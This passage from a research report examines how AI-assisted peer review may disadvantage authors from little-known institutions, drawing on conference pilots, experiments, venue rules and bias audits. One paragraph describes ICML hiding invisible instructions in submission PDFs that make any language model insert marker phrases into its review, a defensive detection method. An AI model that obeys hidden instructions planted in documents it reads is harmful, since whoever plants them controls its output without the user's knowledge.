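A conference can remove several of these obstacles by paying for the tool, as ICLR did when it offered authors free feedback from Google's system. Every author then gets the same model and the same instructions. But the offer helps only people who already plan to submit to that conference. Feedback shortly before a deadline also leaves time to fix an unclear paragraph but not to collect more data. At AAAI-26, the official AI reviews arrived only after submission.

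A preprint server could reach authors in more fields and at an earlier stage. The emails in the preprint trial show that this is practical. Privacy would probably matter to authors, since few of the biologists Lemberger and colleagues surveyed wanted an AI to review every preprint and publish the results. A public list of flaws might also harm an unknown author more than a famous one, whose readers already expect sound work.

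In one proposal that King and Worthington discuss and Turner quotes, a journal would publish its official AI instructions and require authors to submit the resulting review with the paper, along with a letter about any disagreements. This would show newcomers exactly what the journal looks for. But it would also make optional help a condition of submission, which would be fair to authors in under-resourced regions only if the journal paid to run the model.

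### Equal help and an unchanged ranking

Even if everyone had the same AI feedback tool, researchers at little-known institutions would not necessarily publish more in selective venues. If feedback improves every paper equally, the ranking does not change, and a conference with limited space accepts the same papers.

Suppose a famous laboratory has a paper worth 6.0 points before feedback, and colleagues' advice adds 0.8. A researcher at a small college has a better paper, worth 6.3, but gets advice that adds only 0.2. The laboratory's paper ends up ahead, 6.8 to 6.5. The effect of AI feedback depends on the kind of help it provides.

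| Situation | Laboratory | College |
|---|---|---|
| No AI feedback | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| AI gives 0.6 points of advice, all of which good colleagues would also have given | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| AI finds different problems and adds 0.6 to both papers | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| AI asks for experiments, adding 0.9 for the laboratory and 0.3 for the college | 7.7 | 6.8 |

The paper with the better idea ranks higher only in the second row, where AI feedback replaces something the laboratory already had. In the third row, both papers improve and their ranking stays the same. In the last row, the gap triples because the laboratory has the resources to follow the advice.

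Real feedback is probably a mixture of all three. Explaining a method more clearly takes only time, and a good colleague would have asked for it anyway. Other advice takes money to follow. Turner recounts that the psychologist Paul Bloom gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it earlier. A researcher who couldn't afford two more studies would have learned why the paper might fail but could have done little about it.

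The ranking matters less at a journal that accepts every paper above a fixed standard. The college's paper could get in there because it improved from 6.5 to 7.1, regardless of the laboratory's score. Better papers are also good for readers and for the authors' training. These benefits don't narrow the gap at the most selective venues, which count most for jobs and grants.

### How to measure a narrower gap

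A convincing test would offer AI feedback to a random half of authors some months before a deadline and then follow their papers through double-blind review. If $A$ is the acceptance rate, the change in the gap is

$$(A_{\text{offered}} - A_{\text{not offered}})_{\text{little-known}} - (A_{\text{offered}} - A_{\text{not offered}})_{\text{top}}$$

A positive result would mean that the offer helped authors at little-known institutions more than those at top institutions. If it raised acceptance rates from 25% to 29% for the first group and from 35% to 36% for the second, the gap would shrink by 3 percentage points.

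Such a test would need roughly 29,000 papers, or 7,300 in each of the four groups, to detect a 3-point change with 80% power at an acceptance rate of about 30%. Only the biggest conferences receive that many. In a smaller study, experts could score the original and revised versions of each paper without knowing which is which, since scores give more information per paper than a yes-or-no decision.

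The researchers would need to record each author's institution and the income of its country, not just its language. They would also need to know who already used AI, because a free tool adds little for someone with a good subscription. Comparing authors who chose to use a conference's tool with those who did not could not replace random assignment, because the most organized authors may be the most likely to try it, and their papers would probably have done better without it.

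## How AI reviews influence decisions and how small effects add up

A low AI score harms an author only if it changes a decision. So far, most reviewers seem to give AI reviews little weight, and a small penalty in one review out of four would rarely change the result. The same penalty would harm authors far more if decisions were based on the AI score alone, or if the next venue they submitted to relied on the same model.

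### The AAAI-26 pilot

The organizers of AAAI-26 gave their AI reviews very little formal power. In the first of two rounds, each of the 22,977 papers in full review got one AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer.

According to Biswas, the system worked through each paper in five stages:

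| Stage | What the model checked |
|---|---|
| Story | Whether the evidence supports the paper's main claim |
| Presentation | Whether a researcher could easily follow the text |
| Evaluations | Missing comparisons, weak statistics and other faults in the experiments |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables |
| Significance | How the paper compares with related published work |

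The model, OpenAI's GPT-5, could run code to check the experiments and the mathematics. After the five stages, it drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, and OpenAI paid for it.

The significance stage may have disadvantaged some authors. The model's instructions were to look for related work at top-tier venues, and the organizers set the search tool's location to the United States. The model could have missed relevant work in regional journals, though Biswas does not test this.

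To test whether the stages helped, the organizers planted 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The full system did worst on errors about a paper's significance, finding 45%. Similarly, survey respondents' most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly.

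The survey drew 5,834 responses, each about a single review. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead in finding technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). They also thought AI reviews overemphasized minor issues. 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% of reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

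The 13.8% figure mostly describes reviewers, not the people who made the decisions. Of the 1,434 responses about AI reviews in this group, 1,305 came from ordinary reviewers, 117 from senior committee members and only 12 from area chairs. The figure is still not negligible, because if each of a paper's two reviewers independently had a 13.8% chance of changing their view, at least one would do so on about a quarter of papers. Respondents were not asked whether they had become more or less favourable.

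The survey compares the quality of AI and human reviews, and neither the main text nor the appendix gives results by institution or country. The model that checked the finished reviews for clues to the authors' identities also looked for judgements that might reflect an author's gender or location. Biswas mentions no such judgements, but the check could catch only explicit remarks and would miss slightly harsher criticism spread over thousands of reviews.

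The pilot also had no comparison group, because every paper in full review received an AI review, so the conference's decisions cannot show what would have happened without AI reviews. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first round could not reply to the AI review, even though senior committee members and area chairs could use it when rejecting those papers.

### AI help for reviewers at ICLR

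A year earlier, ICLR had tried a milder form of AI help, this time with a comparison group. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly divided the conference's papers into three equal groups. Reviewers in the first group got no AI feedback on their draft reviews, while half of those in the second group and all of those in the third were selected to receive it.

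The feedback came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed them to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest scores or new criticisms, and area chairs never saw the feedback.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the comparison group, so the feedback itself prompted a revision in roughly one review in six. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89% of 100 cases taken from reviewers who had followed most of the suggestions.

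Of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but given the size of the groups, the result is compatible with anything from a very small loss to a gain of about 3 percentage points. Thakkar and colleagues did not access any information that identified authors, so they could not compare the effect across institutions.

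AI can affect a decision more directly when it helps write the review. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used GPTZero to estimate that at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. AI-assisted reviews gave scores that were on average 0.14 points higher than those from human reviews of the same paper.

They then matched 2,580 papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with papers on similar topics that had none. The two papers' scores had to be identical once the AI-assisted review and one human review of the other paper were set aside. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could match one with human scores of 5, 6 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher. Among borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6, the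 difference was 4.9 percentage points.

This comparison cannot prove that AI help caused the difference. Reviewers who use chatbots may be more lenient anyway, and GPTZero cannot distinguish reviewers who delegated the judgement from those who delegated only the wording. Kim and colleagues, whose ICML experiment assigned AI policies at random, found effects that were small or close to zero. The bonus that Russo Latona and colleagues found would favour prestigious institutions only if AI-assisted reviewers were more generous to them, which the study did not test.

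### How far people follow AI advice

Editors and area chairs can discount a review they find unconvincing. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, examined whether this happens at *Organization Science*, a management journal they help to edit. Among about 3,470 papers that went to reviewers, editors were not clearly more likely to reject a paper when its reviews contained more AI text. The estimated difference in rejection rates between papers with entirely human-written reviews and those with entirely AI-written reviews was 3 to 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

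Gartenberg and colleagues think that editors probably ignored the AI-written reviews and relied on their own judgement or on the human reviewers, but the margin of error is wide, so a substantial effect is still possible. Working independently of the AI-written reviews also took editors a lot of work. To cope with rising submissions, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. A journal that cannot find more editors may have to rely more on the reviews it gets.

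If editors did follow AI-written reviews, they would also hear less about a paper's data. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's habits, and found that reviews with more AI text focused more on theory and less on data. This emphasis might hurt a researcher whose main contribution is a carefully collected dataset from a little-studied region, though the study did not examine that effect.

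Scores at ICLR 2026 also hint that decisions depend more on human reviews than on AI reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compares the two kinds of review on 8,015 papers that had both. In a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71%. Part of this gap may arise because most papers had more human reviews than AI reviews, and an average of several scores is more reliable than a single score.

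Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026), in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, interviewed 27 area chairs at AI conferences, who were cautious about using AI tools in their work and well aware of the tools' limits. How they would behave with many papers to handle and a deadline is less certain.

Experiments on other kinds of selection suggest that people follow AI advice. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025), 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries to a competition on global health equity. Some worked without AI, some saw recommendations from GPT-4, and some also saw its reasons. A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when they rejected an entry. Seeing its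 reasons made them rely on it more.

A fluent explanation can make bad advice more persuasive, even though explanations are supposed to help people spot it. An AI review consists almost entirely of explanation, so leaving out the score, as AAAI-26 did, may not reduce the review's influence much.

More accurate AI can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and gave some recruiters algorithmic recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm put in less effort and assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. An editor who has seen a model catch many real errors might likewise stop checking its criticisms. However, screening a CV is much quicker than judging a paper, and editors usually know their field well, so this experiment cannot show how strongly AI advice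 would affect editors.

Russo Latona and colleagues see a particular danger in area chairs' summaries. A paper has several reviews but only one summary, so no second summary can correct a mistake. Summaries are also short, which makes AI use harder to detect. And because models tend to rate their own output more highly, a chatbot that summarizes the reviews might give more weight to AI-written ones.

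### What a small penalty costs

An example with assumed numbers shows how the weight of an AI score affects the harm it does. Suppose a conference gives each paper four reviews and accepts the top 30% by average score, and the averages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. One of the four reviews comes from an AI that takes 0.3 points off papers from little-known institutions. That deduction is within the range of 0.2 to 0.6 points that most models showed when told about an author's reputation, but well above the effect of affiliation in some audits.

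For a paper from a little-known institution, the chance of acceptance is then

$$1 - \Phi\left(0.524 + \frac{w \times b}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the penalty, $w$ is the share of the decision that depends on AI scores, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The function $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value, and 0.524 is the value that the top 30% exceed.

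| How AI scores count | Fall in the deciding score | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 30.0% |
| One of four reviews | 0.075 points | 27.9% |
| Two of four reviews, same model | 0.15 points | 25.8% |
| AI score decides alone | 0.30 points | 21.9% |

With one AI review in four, the penalty lowers the acceptance rate by 2.1 percentage points. The loss falls entirely on papers that would have exceeded the acceptance threshold by less than 0.075 points, about one in fourteen of those otherwise accepted. If the smallest gap found in an audit, about 0.05 points, is a better estimate of the penalty, the acceptance rate would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points.

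No individual author would notice a loss of 2.1 percentage points in the chance of acceptance. Someone who submits ten different papers, once each, can expect 3.0 acceptances without the penalty and 2.8 with it, while luck alone typically moves the total up or down by about 1.4. But across 10,000 such papers, the penalty would remove more than 200 acceptances.

If the AI score alone decides acceptance, the loss grows to 8.1 points. This assumes that AI scores vary as much as the averages of four reviews. In several experiments, though, models gave good and bad papers rather similar scores, and a fixed penalty does more harm when scores are closer together. If the standard deviation of the AI scores were 0.6 points, the same 0.3-point penalty would cut the chance of acceptance to 15.3%, about half of what it should be.

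In practice, the penalty would also be spread less evenly across papers. Reviewers at ICLR 2026 could give only even scores from 0 to 10, so nobody could take exactly 0.3 points off a score. A model could produce the same average penalty by taking 2 points off 15% of papers. With one AI review in four, the overall chance of acceptance would be 28.1%, almost the same as before, but it would fall to 17.3% for the penalized papers.

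The example keeps the acceptance bar fixed, although most conferences have limited space. If half of all papers faced the penalty and the number of places stayed the same, the bar would drop slightly. About 28.9% of the penalized papers would then be accepted, compared with about 31.1% of the others.

By the same arithmetic, an extra 0.14 points in one of about four reviews at ICLR 2024 should raise acceptance by roughly 1 percentage point, yet Russo Latona and colleagues found a difference of 3.1 points. The text of AI-assisted reviews may have influenced area chairs separately from the score, or the matched papers may have differed in some other way. Chance could also explain the gap, since the margin of error on the 3.1-point estimate is nearly 3 points.

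### Several submissions and the same model

Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, which gives them some protection against an unlucky or biased review. If each venue's verdict is independent and the chance of acceptance is $p$, the chance of at least one acceptance in $n$ submissions is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

An author with a 30% chance of acceptance per submission has a 65.7% chance of being accepted at least once in three independent submissions. If one of the four reviews of each submission carries the penalty, those chances fall to 27.9% and 62.5%. An author who keeps submitting until the paper is accepted needs 3.3 submissions on average without the penalty and 3.6 with it. If each round takes six months, the penalty adds about a month and a half.

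If the second and third venues repeat the first verdict because they use the same model in the same way and the paper has not changed, resubmitting does not raise the paper's chance of acceptance.

| Three submissions | No penalty | With penalty | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verdicts, one AI review in four | 65.7% | 62.5% | 5% |
| One repeated verdict, one AI review in four | 30.0% | 27.9% | 7% |
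| Independent verdicts, AI score decides alone | 65.7% | 52.4% | 20% |
| One repeated verdict, AI score decides alone | 30.0% | 21.9% | 27% |

Repetition somewhat increases the relative loss from the penalty, but it does far more harm by removing the second chance. This hurts every author whose paper the model underrates. If the model underrates papers from little-known institutions more often, their authors will also most need another venue.

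Both assumptions are extreme. An exact repeat is realistic only if the AI decides more or less alone. When it writes only one of four reviews, the three human reviewers at the next venue will rarely all agree with the earlier ones. Human verdicts are not fully independent, because a weak paper will probably fail everywhere and the same people often review for several conferences. Russo Latona and colleagues found a 53.4% overlap between the reviewers of ICLR 2024 and those of NeurIPS 2023. Authors also revise their papers between submissions, which can change even a model's verdict.

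Different AI reviewers agree only partly with one another. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, and only 0.15 between AI and human scores. At WSDM, the correlation between two blind human reviewers was about 0.37. The 0.49 and 0.37 figures come from different conferences and scales, but they suggest that different models agree only somewhat more than people do. Two reviews of the same paper by the same model would presumably agree more closely.

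AI reviewers' comments are also more alike than those of human reviewers. The researchers generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers and measured the similarity of the texts on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning and wording. Two AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.882, compared with 0.811 for two human reviews. Some of this similarity is only style. Claude, for example, used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. But the difference between AI and human reviews grew when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so the criticisms themselves seem more alike.

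Among the 75,800 real reviews from ICLR 2026, the difference was much smaller. Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. Reviewers who use AI choose their own models and instructions, which probably preserves some variety. A conference that ran one official system on every paper would lose that variety.

Models that disagree about most papers can still share a bias, such as the preference for prestigious universities found in the audits. If a conference averaged the scores of five such models, one model's odd judgement of a paper would matter less, because averaging cancels out much of the random error. The average would still contain any bias that all five models learned from similar data.

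Shared errors can arise within a single venue too. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) argues that two reviewers who see the same AI assessment may repeat its mistakes and overlook the same problems. The editor then learns less from two reviewers, so a journal might do better to give the assessment to only one of them. Gans suggests that journals test this by randomly varying who receives it and comparing how often reviewers disagree.

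Journals cannot fully control this, because some reviewers use chatbots in secret, a practice that *Fighting Fire with Fire* calls "shadow AI". Pangram's makers classed 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. If those reviews were spread over papers at random, about one in five papers with four reviewers would have had at least two of them. An area chair who reads the same objection in two reviews may reasonably treat it as confirmed, without knowing that both reviews came from one model.

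To measure how such effects build up over a career, researchers would need records of which model read each paper, whether it saw the authors' names, what it wrote and how the editor used it. They would also have to follow rejected papers to their next venues and compare authors' later publications, grants and jobs. The AAAI-26 survey and the ICLR 2025 trial each cover one round of decisions at one conference. The Dutch study of grant applicants needed eight years of data to show how much two careers can diverge after a narrow decision, but conferences have used official AI reviews on a large scale only since 2025.

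## Rules that journals and conferences have adopted

Most rules on AI in peer review aim to keep papers confidential and to make a person responsible for each review. Few mention bias towards famous institutions, but the rules still affect it because they help determine which models read a paper and whether the authors' names are on it.

A venue can ban reviewers from using AI, allow them limited use of it, supply an approved tool, or issue official AI reviews. Some venues combine these approaches. AAAI tells its reviewers not to put papers into language models, but in 2025 its organizers ran a language model on every paper in full review.

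### Bans, limited help and disclosure

Kim and colleagues compared the rules for reviewers at computer science conferences and two general science journals in 2025 and 2026.

| Rule | What reviewers may use a model for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nothing | ICML 2025; CVPR 2026 and ECCV 2026 (computer vision) |
| Language help | Grammar, spelling and clarity | CHI, *Nature*, *PNAS* |
| Background help | Also understanding concepts or checking proofs | NeurIPS 2025, ACL Rolling Review |
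| Disclosure | No particular use banned | ICLR 2026; COLM 2026 (language modelling) |

Venues with the same type of rule can differ on whether reviewers may give a model the paper. CHI and other conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) forbid it, while *Nature* allows it with secure, non-public tools. This difference matters more for prestige bias than whether reviewers may use a model to polish their reviews, because an uploaded single-blind manuscript usually includes the authors' names. The ACM's policy, as quoted in ACM RESPECT's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, also forbids reviewers from uploading "any information about the authors". This rule is meant to protect confidentiality, but it would also keep names away from outside models if reviewers obeyed it.

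Journal publishers are mostly strict about reviewers' use of AI. According to Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, *Science* bans generative AI in reviewing, while PLOS and Wiley let reviewers use it to translate or edit their own comments. A complete ban takes that help away from reviewers who are less fluent in English. On authors' use of AI, Hoch cites a position statement by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals.

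The Academy of Management forbids its journals' reviewers to generate reports with AI and forbids editors to share manuscripts or reviews with AI. The rule for editors matters because journal editors usually see authors' names even under double-blind review. Many other rules focus on reviewers. ICML gave its area chairs no specific guidance on AI use in 2026, and 46.9% of those who answered Kim and colleagues' survey had used a language model. Nearly half of the users who described their use had used it to combine the reviewers' views, which can directly influence the decision.

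Venues with disclosure rules allow more uses of AI but ask people to report them. After complaints about AI-written reviews, ICLR (2025) reminded authors and reviewers that they must disclose any use of a language model and are responsible for its output. QIP, a quantum information conference, has a field on its review form for the nature and extent of AI use, according to its *Policy for AI in Reviewing*. An editor worried about prestige bias would also need to know which model the reviewer used and whether the file given to the model included the title page.

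ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* also requires authors to include a section on AI use in every paper. FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it with disclosure in 2027 (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). The change helps authors who need AI to write good English. But disclosure could also provoke the suspicion that some of Lepp and Smith's interviewees tried to avoid by removing signs of ChatGPT from their papers.

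### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML 2026 had two rules in force at once, one that banned reviewers from using language models and one that permitted limited use. Under the permissive rule, reviewers could give a paper to a model if the provider did not train on the paper and limited how long it kept the data. They could ask the model to explain concepts, find related work and polish the final review, but not to summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review.

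Authors could insist on the ban, and they did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. Those who insisted and also reviewed for the conference had to be willing to work under the ban themselves. The organizers randomly placed 10% of the remaining papers under the ban, which allowed a fair comparison between the two rules.

| | Ban | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
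| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The rule made almost no difference to scores or decisions. With these sample sizes, the true acceptance rate under the ban could be from about 1.7 percentage points lower to 2.7 points higher than under the permissive rule. Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned a rule to some of the reviewers who had accepted either rule, and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. The average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a margin of error of 0.07.

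These figures measure the effect of the rule, which is smaller than the effect of AI use if many reviewers ignore the rule. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted a forbidden use. If the rule affects scores only by changing whether AI helps with a review, then

$$\text{effect of AI on a review} = \frac{\text{effect of the rule}}{\text{share of reviews in which the rule changed AI use}}$$

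Reported AI use was 69 percentage points higher under the permissive rule than under the ban. Dividing the margin of error by 0.69 raises it from 0.07 to 0.10 score points, which still makes a large effect unlikely. But when Kim and colleagues ran the randomly assigned reviewers' reviews through Pangram, it classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive rule. Dividing by this smaller difference of 12.8 percentage points gives a margin of about half a score point, so AI could have noticeably raised or lowered scores in the reviews it influenced.

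Kim and colleagues did not compare the effects by authors' institution or region. They broke down some survey answers by the reviewers' experience, position and time at English-speaking institutions, but this does not show how the rules affected different authors. The effects could still differ between groups of authors even though the averages were near zero.

ICML has the data to check this. If half the randomized papers came from better-known institutions, researchers could estimate how much the effect on scores differs between the two groups to within about 0.07 points. For acceptance rates, the margin of error would be more than 4 percentage points, too wide to detect a small bias. The experiment still would not show what happens at a single-blind journal, because ICML hides authors' names from its reviewers.

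### Enforcing a ban

ICML used hidden text to catch some reviewers who broke its ban on using language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000 and added invisible instructions to the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the file and copied the model's answer, the phrases would appear in the review. A person checked every match, and the estimated chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban was 1 in 10,000.

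The method flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers by authors who had agreed to review in return for submitting. It also removed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. The flagged reviews made up about 1.5% of those under the ban, far below the share of surveyed reviewers who admitted breaking it. This gap is unsurprising because the method misses reviewers who ask a chatbot to polish a paragraph without uploading the PDF. Reviewers could also remove the instructions if they knew about the trick, which was public for almost the entire review period.

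Hidden text is probably fairer than AI-text detectors to reviewers who write in a second language. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, which found that the detectors often classed human reviews polished by AI as machine-written. At a large conference, even a low error rate would lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations. ICML's penalty is also unfair, because the reviewer's co-authors lose their paper too. That loss hurts a student with one submission more than a large laboratory with twenty.

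A ban may drive AI use into private accounts, where nobody can remove the authors' names first, but it also reduces use. If reviewers at a single-blind journal behaved as ICML's did, and everyone who used a model uploaded the manuscript, 22.5% of reviewers would show a model the authors' names under a ban. Under a permissive rule that told reviewers to remove the title page, 91.5% would upload the paper, so fewer reviewers would reveal names than under the ban only if more than three-quarters of those uploading it obeyed. A permissive rule therefore does not necessarily limit prestige bias better than a ban, even though it better reflects what reviewers do.

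### Approved tools and official AI reviews

In 2025, NeurIPS told reviewers not to share submissions with "any LLMs". Its *Main Track Handbook 2026* narrows this ban to "unsanctioned LLMs". The conference also built its own approved chat interface into OpenReview, the website where reviewers work, and tested it on papers whose authors and reviewers had agreed to take part.

For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigned reviewers to work without AI, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and more structured guidance. Area chairs then rated the reviews without knowing which group each came from. The system recorded everything reviewers typed and the model produced.

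An approved tool gives every reviewer the same model, whatever their university pays for. The conference can also test the tool for bias in advance and give it anonymous papers. But any bias in the model could affect every paper it helps to review.

The NeurIPS records contain random strings in place of identities. This protects the participants, but nobody can tell from the records alone whether the model helped famous institutions. The organizers could solve this by attaching a rough code for the institution's rank and the country's income before removing the names.

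Venues have still more control over official AI reviews. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), AAAI gave the system only the anonymous PDF, and the company that ran the model could not train on it. Senior committee members had to remove harmful content, and people made all the decisions. But the system could search the web, so it may not have been fully blinded.

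AAAI also planned to have an AI summarize the discussion of each paper after the reviewers finished. This summary might have more influence than the review, because it comes last and a busy area chair may read it most carefully.

Kim and colleagues report that in 2026 EMNLP, a language processing conference, experimented with AI reviews by showing them only to authors, after they had replied to the human reviewers. The AI reviews could not influence the human ones, but the organizers could still compare several systems. A conference could use the same design to look for prestige bias without putting any author at risk. At ICML, 53.9% of survey respondents supported some kind of trial of official AI reviews, and more of them wanted authors to opt in than wanted an AI review for every paper.

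### The CHI 2027 pilot

CHI has limited AI to administrative work and early screening. The conference's process guide explains what each tool does and where a person decides.

| Tool | What it produces | What it cannot do | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | A list of missing reviewer details, ORCIDs and topic descriptors | Reject a paper | Authors get a short time to fix problems before screening |
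| Matching | Suggested area chairs and three possible reviewers | Impose a reviewer | The area chair can choose someone else |
| Desk-reject support | A flag on papers that may break the rules or fall outside the scope | Desk-reject a paper | Area chairs and the chairs above them check each flag |
| Rubric report (not used in 2027) | An assessment of originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity | Decide the outcome | The area chair would read the paper, and two more senior chairs would confirm an early rejection |

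Researchers criticized the rubric report as soon as they noticed it. On 27 August, Crichton (2026) wrote that area chairs would use AI summaries to desk-reject 40–50% of submissions, though the process guide sets no such target. Echtler (2026) asked CHI to publish the rubric or prompt and name the model. Two days later, Cox and colleagues listed the tool as not in use for 2027. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the criticism influenced this decision.

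The desk-reject tool remains, and human checks may not remove all of its bias. Suppose it flags 10% of papers from famous universities and 20% of equally good papers from elsewhere, and area chairs reject 30% of the papers they check. Even if they treat every flagged paper alike, they will reject 3% of the first group and 6% of the second, because they check twice the share of papers from the second group. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that promising a "human in the loop" is not enough.

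Some of CHI's grounds for desk rejection could affect little-known institutions more. The grounds for CHI 2027 include many typos, missing references and too little connection to earlier research in the field, all of which an experienced colleague would usually catch. Another ground is revealing the authors' institution, for example by naming where a study took place. The rule protects anonymity, but it could be awkward for a team studying one particular town.

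### Where the rules mention fairness

Venues mostly cite confidentiality and responsibility as reasons for their rules. Hoch lists four risks of AI in peer review: leaks of unpublished work, shallow assessment, reviewers who pass off AI text as their own, and easier manipulation by paper mills. None of these risks concerns unequal treatment of authors.

ICML goes further by letting authors refuse the use of AI in reviewing their papers. It also promises to correct for any systematic difference in scores between reviewers under its two rules. This protects authors from getting lower scores because of the rule their reviewers followed, but it would not correct a bias that both groups share. Cox and colleagues ask whether CHI's tools might disadvantage qualitative or unconventional research, which is a concern about method rather than institution.

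Administrative rules can also treat authors unequally. FAccT uses OpenReview, which may take a couple of weeks to verify the profile of someone without an institutional affiliation. In a post dated 15 October, Jacobs and colleagues advised unaffiliated authors to create an account by 16 October 2026. They could still apply later, but their accounts would be less certain to be ready by the submission deadline.

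### What small journals can afford

A small journal can easily copy a large publisher's ban, but it will struggle to enforce it. ICML could punish reviewers who broke its rules because most of them had papers under review at the same conference. A journal's reviewers are usually volunteers with no papers pending there. If the editor discards an AI-written review, the journal has to find another reviewer, and the author has to wait.

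Computing costs are less of an obstacle. At AAAI-26's price of under $1 per paper, a journal with 300 submissions a year would pay less than $300. Editors' time is a bigger problem. If an editor spent fifteen minutes per manuscript making an anonymous copy and checking the AI review, that would take 75 hours a year, often unpaid. OpenAI also paid AAAI-26's bill, and the conference had a team to build and test the system (Biswas lists twelve co-authors on the report).

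Large publishers can spread the cost of secure in-house tools over hundreds of journals. Hoch argues that these tools are safer than reviewers' own because the publisher controls where the data goes. An independent journal in an under-resourced region would probably have to trust an outside company's terms or go without. Strict security requirements could therefore make help from these tools hardest to get for the journals that most need it.

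Such a journal can still protect its authors with little effort by asking them to submit the title page as a separate file and sending reviewers only the rest. This would work even under single-blind review if the journal named the authors in the invitation but not in the manuscript. A reviewer who broke the rules and uploaded the paper to a private chatbot would then be less likely to include the authors' names.

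## Testing an AI review system for bias and correcting it

A journal or conference can measure the bias of an AI reviewer before the system affects any author. It should run its own test, because published audits disagree and a model's instructions can change how it responds to an author's details. The computing is cheap, but finding enough papers and agreeing on how much bias is acceptable are harder.

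### The audit before use

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that a journal could adapt to test for prestige bias. The researchers took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the statement of how the authors had used AI. The statements ranged from no AI use to AI having written the entire paper. Six AI reviewers rated the papers and gave two separate reviews of each version they received. For a counterfactual audit of prestige, the journal would change the author's institution instead.

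The journal should test the system on borderline papers, since a small bias is most likely to change the decision on those. The papers should come from a round too recent to be in the model's training data. Only large venues will have many borderline papers. ICLR had 395 in 2019 and 3,613 in 2025, by the definition Ibrahim and colleagues used.

Each paper needs four versions, so that the journal can separate the effect of the institution from that of the country.

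| | Rich country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked university | A | B |
| Lower-ranked university | C | D |

The effect of rank is the average of A − C and B − D, and the effect of country is the average of A − B and C − D. This works only if the two universities in each row have similar ranks. MIT would be a bad choice for A, because few poorer countries have a university ranked that high. The journal should use real universities. It should also use the same set of author names in all four versions, unlike Macharla Vasu and colleagues in their affiliation audit.

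The journal also has to check that its audit can find bias. For this reason, Leysen and colleagues included the paper written entirely by AI, and every reviewer marked it down. A journal could instruct a copy of its system to favour famous universities. If the audit missed that bias, a clean result for the real system would be weak evidence that it is unbiased.

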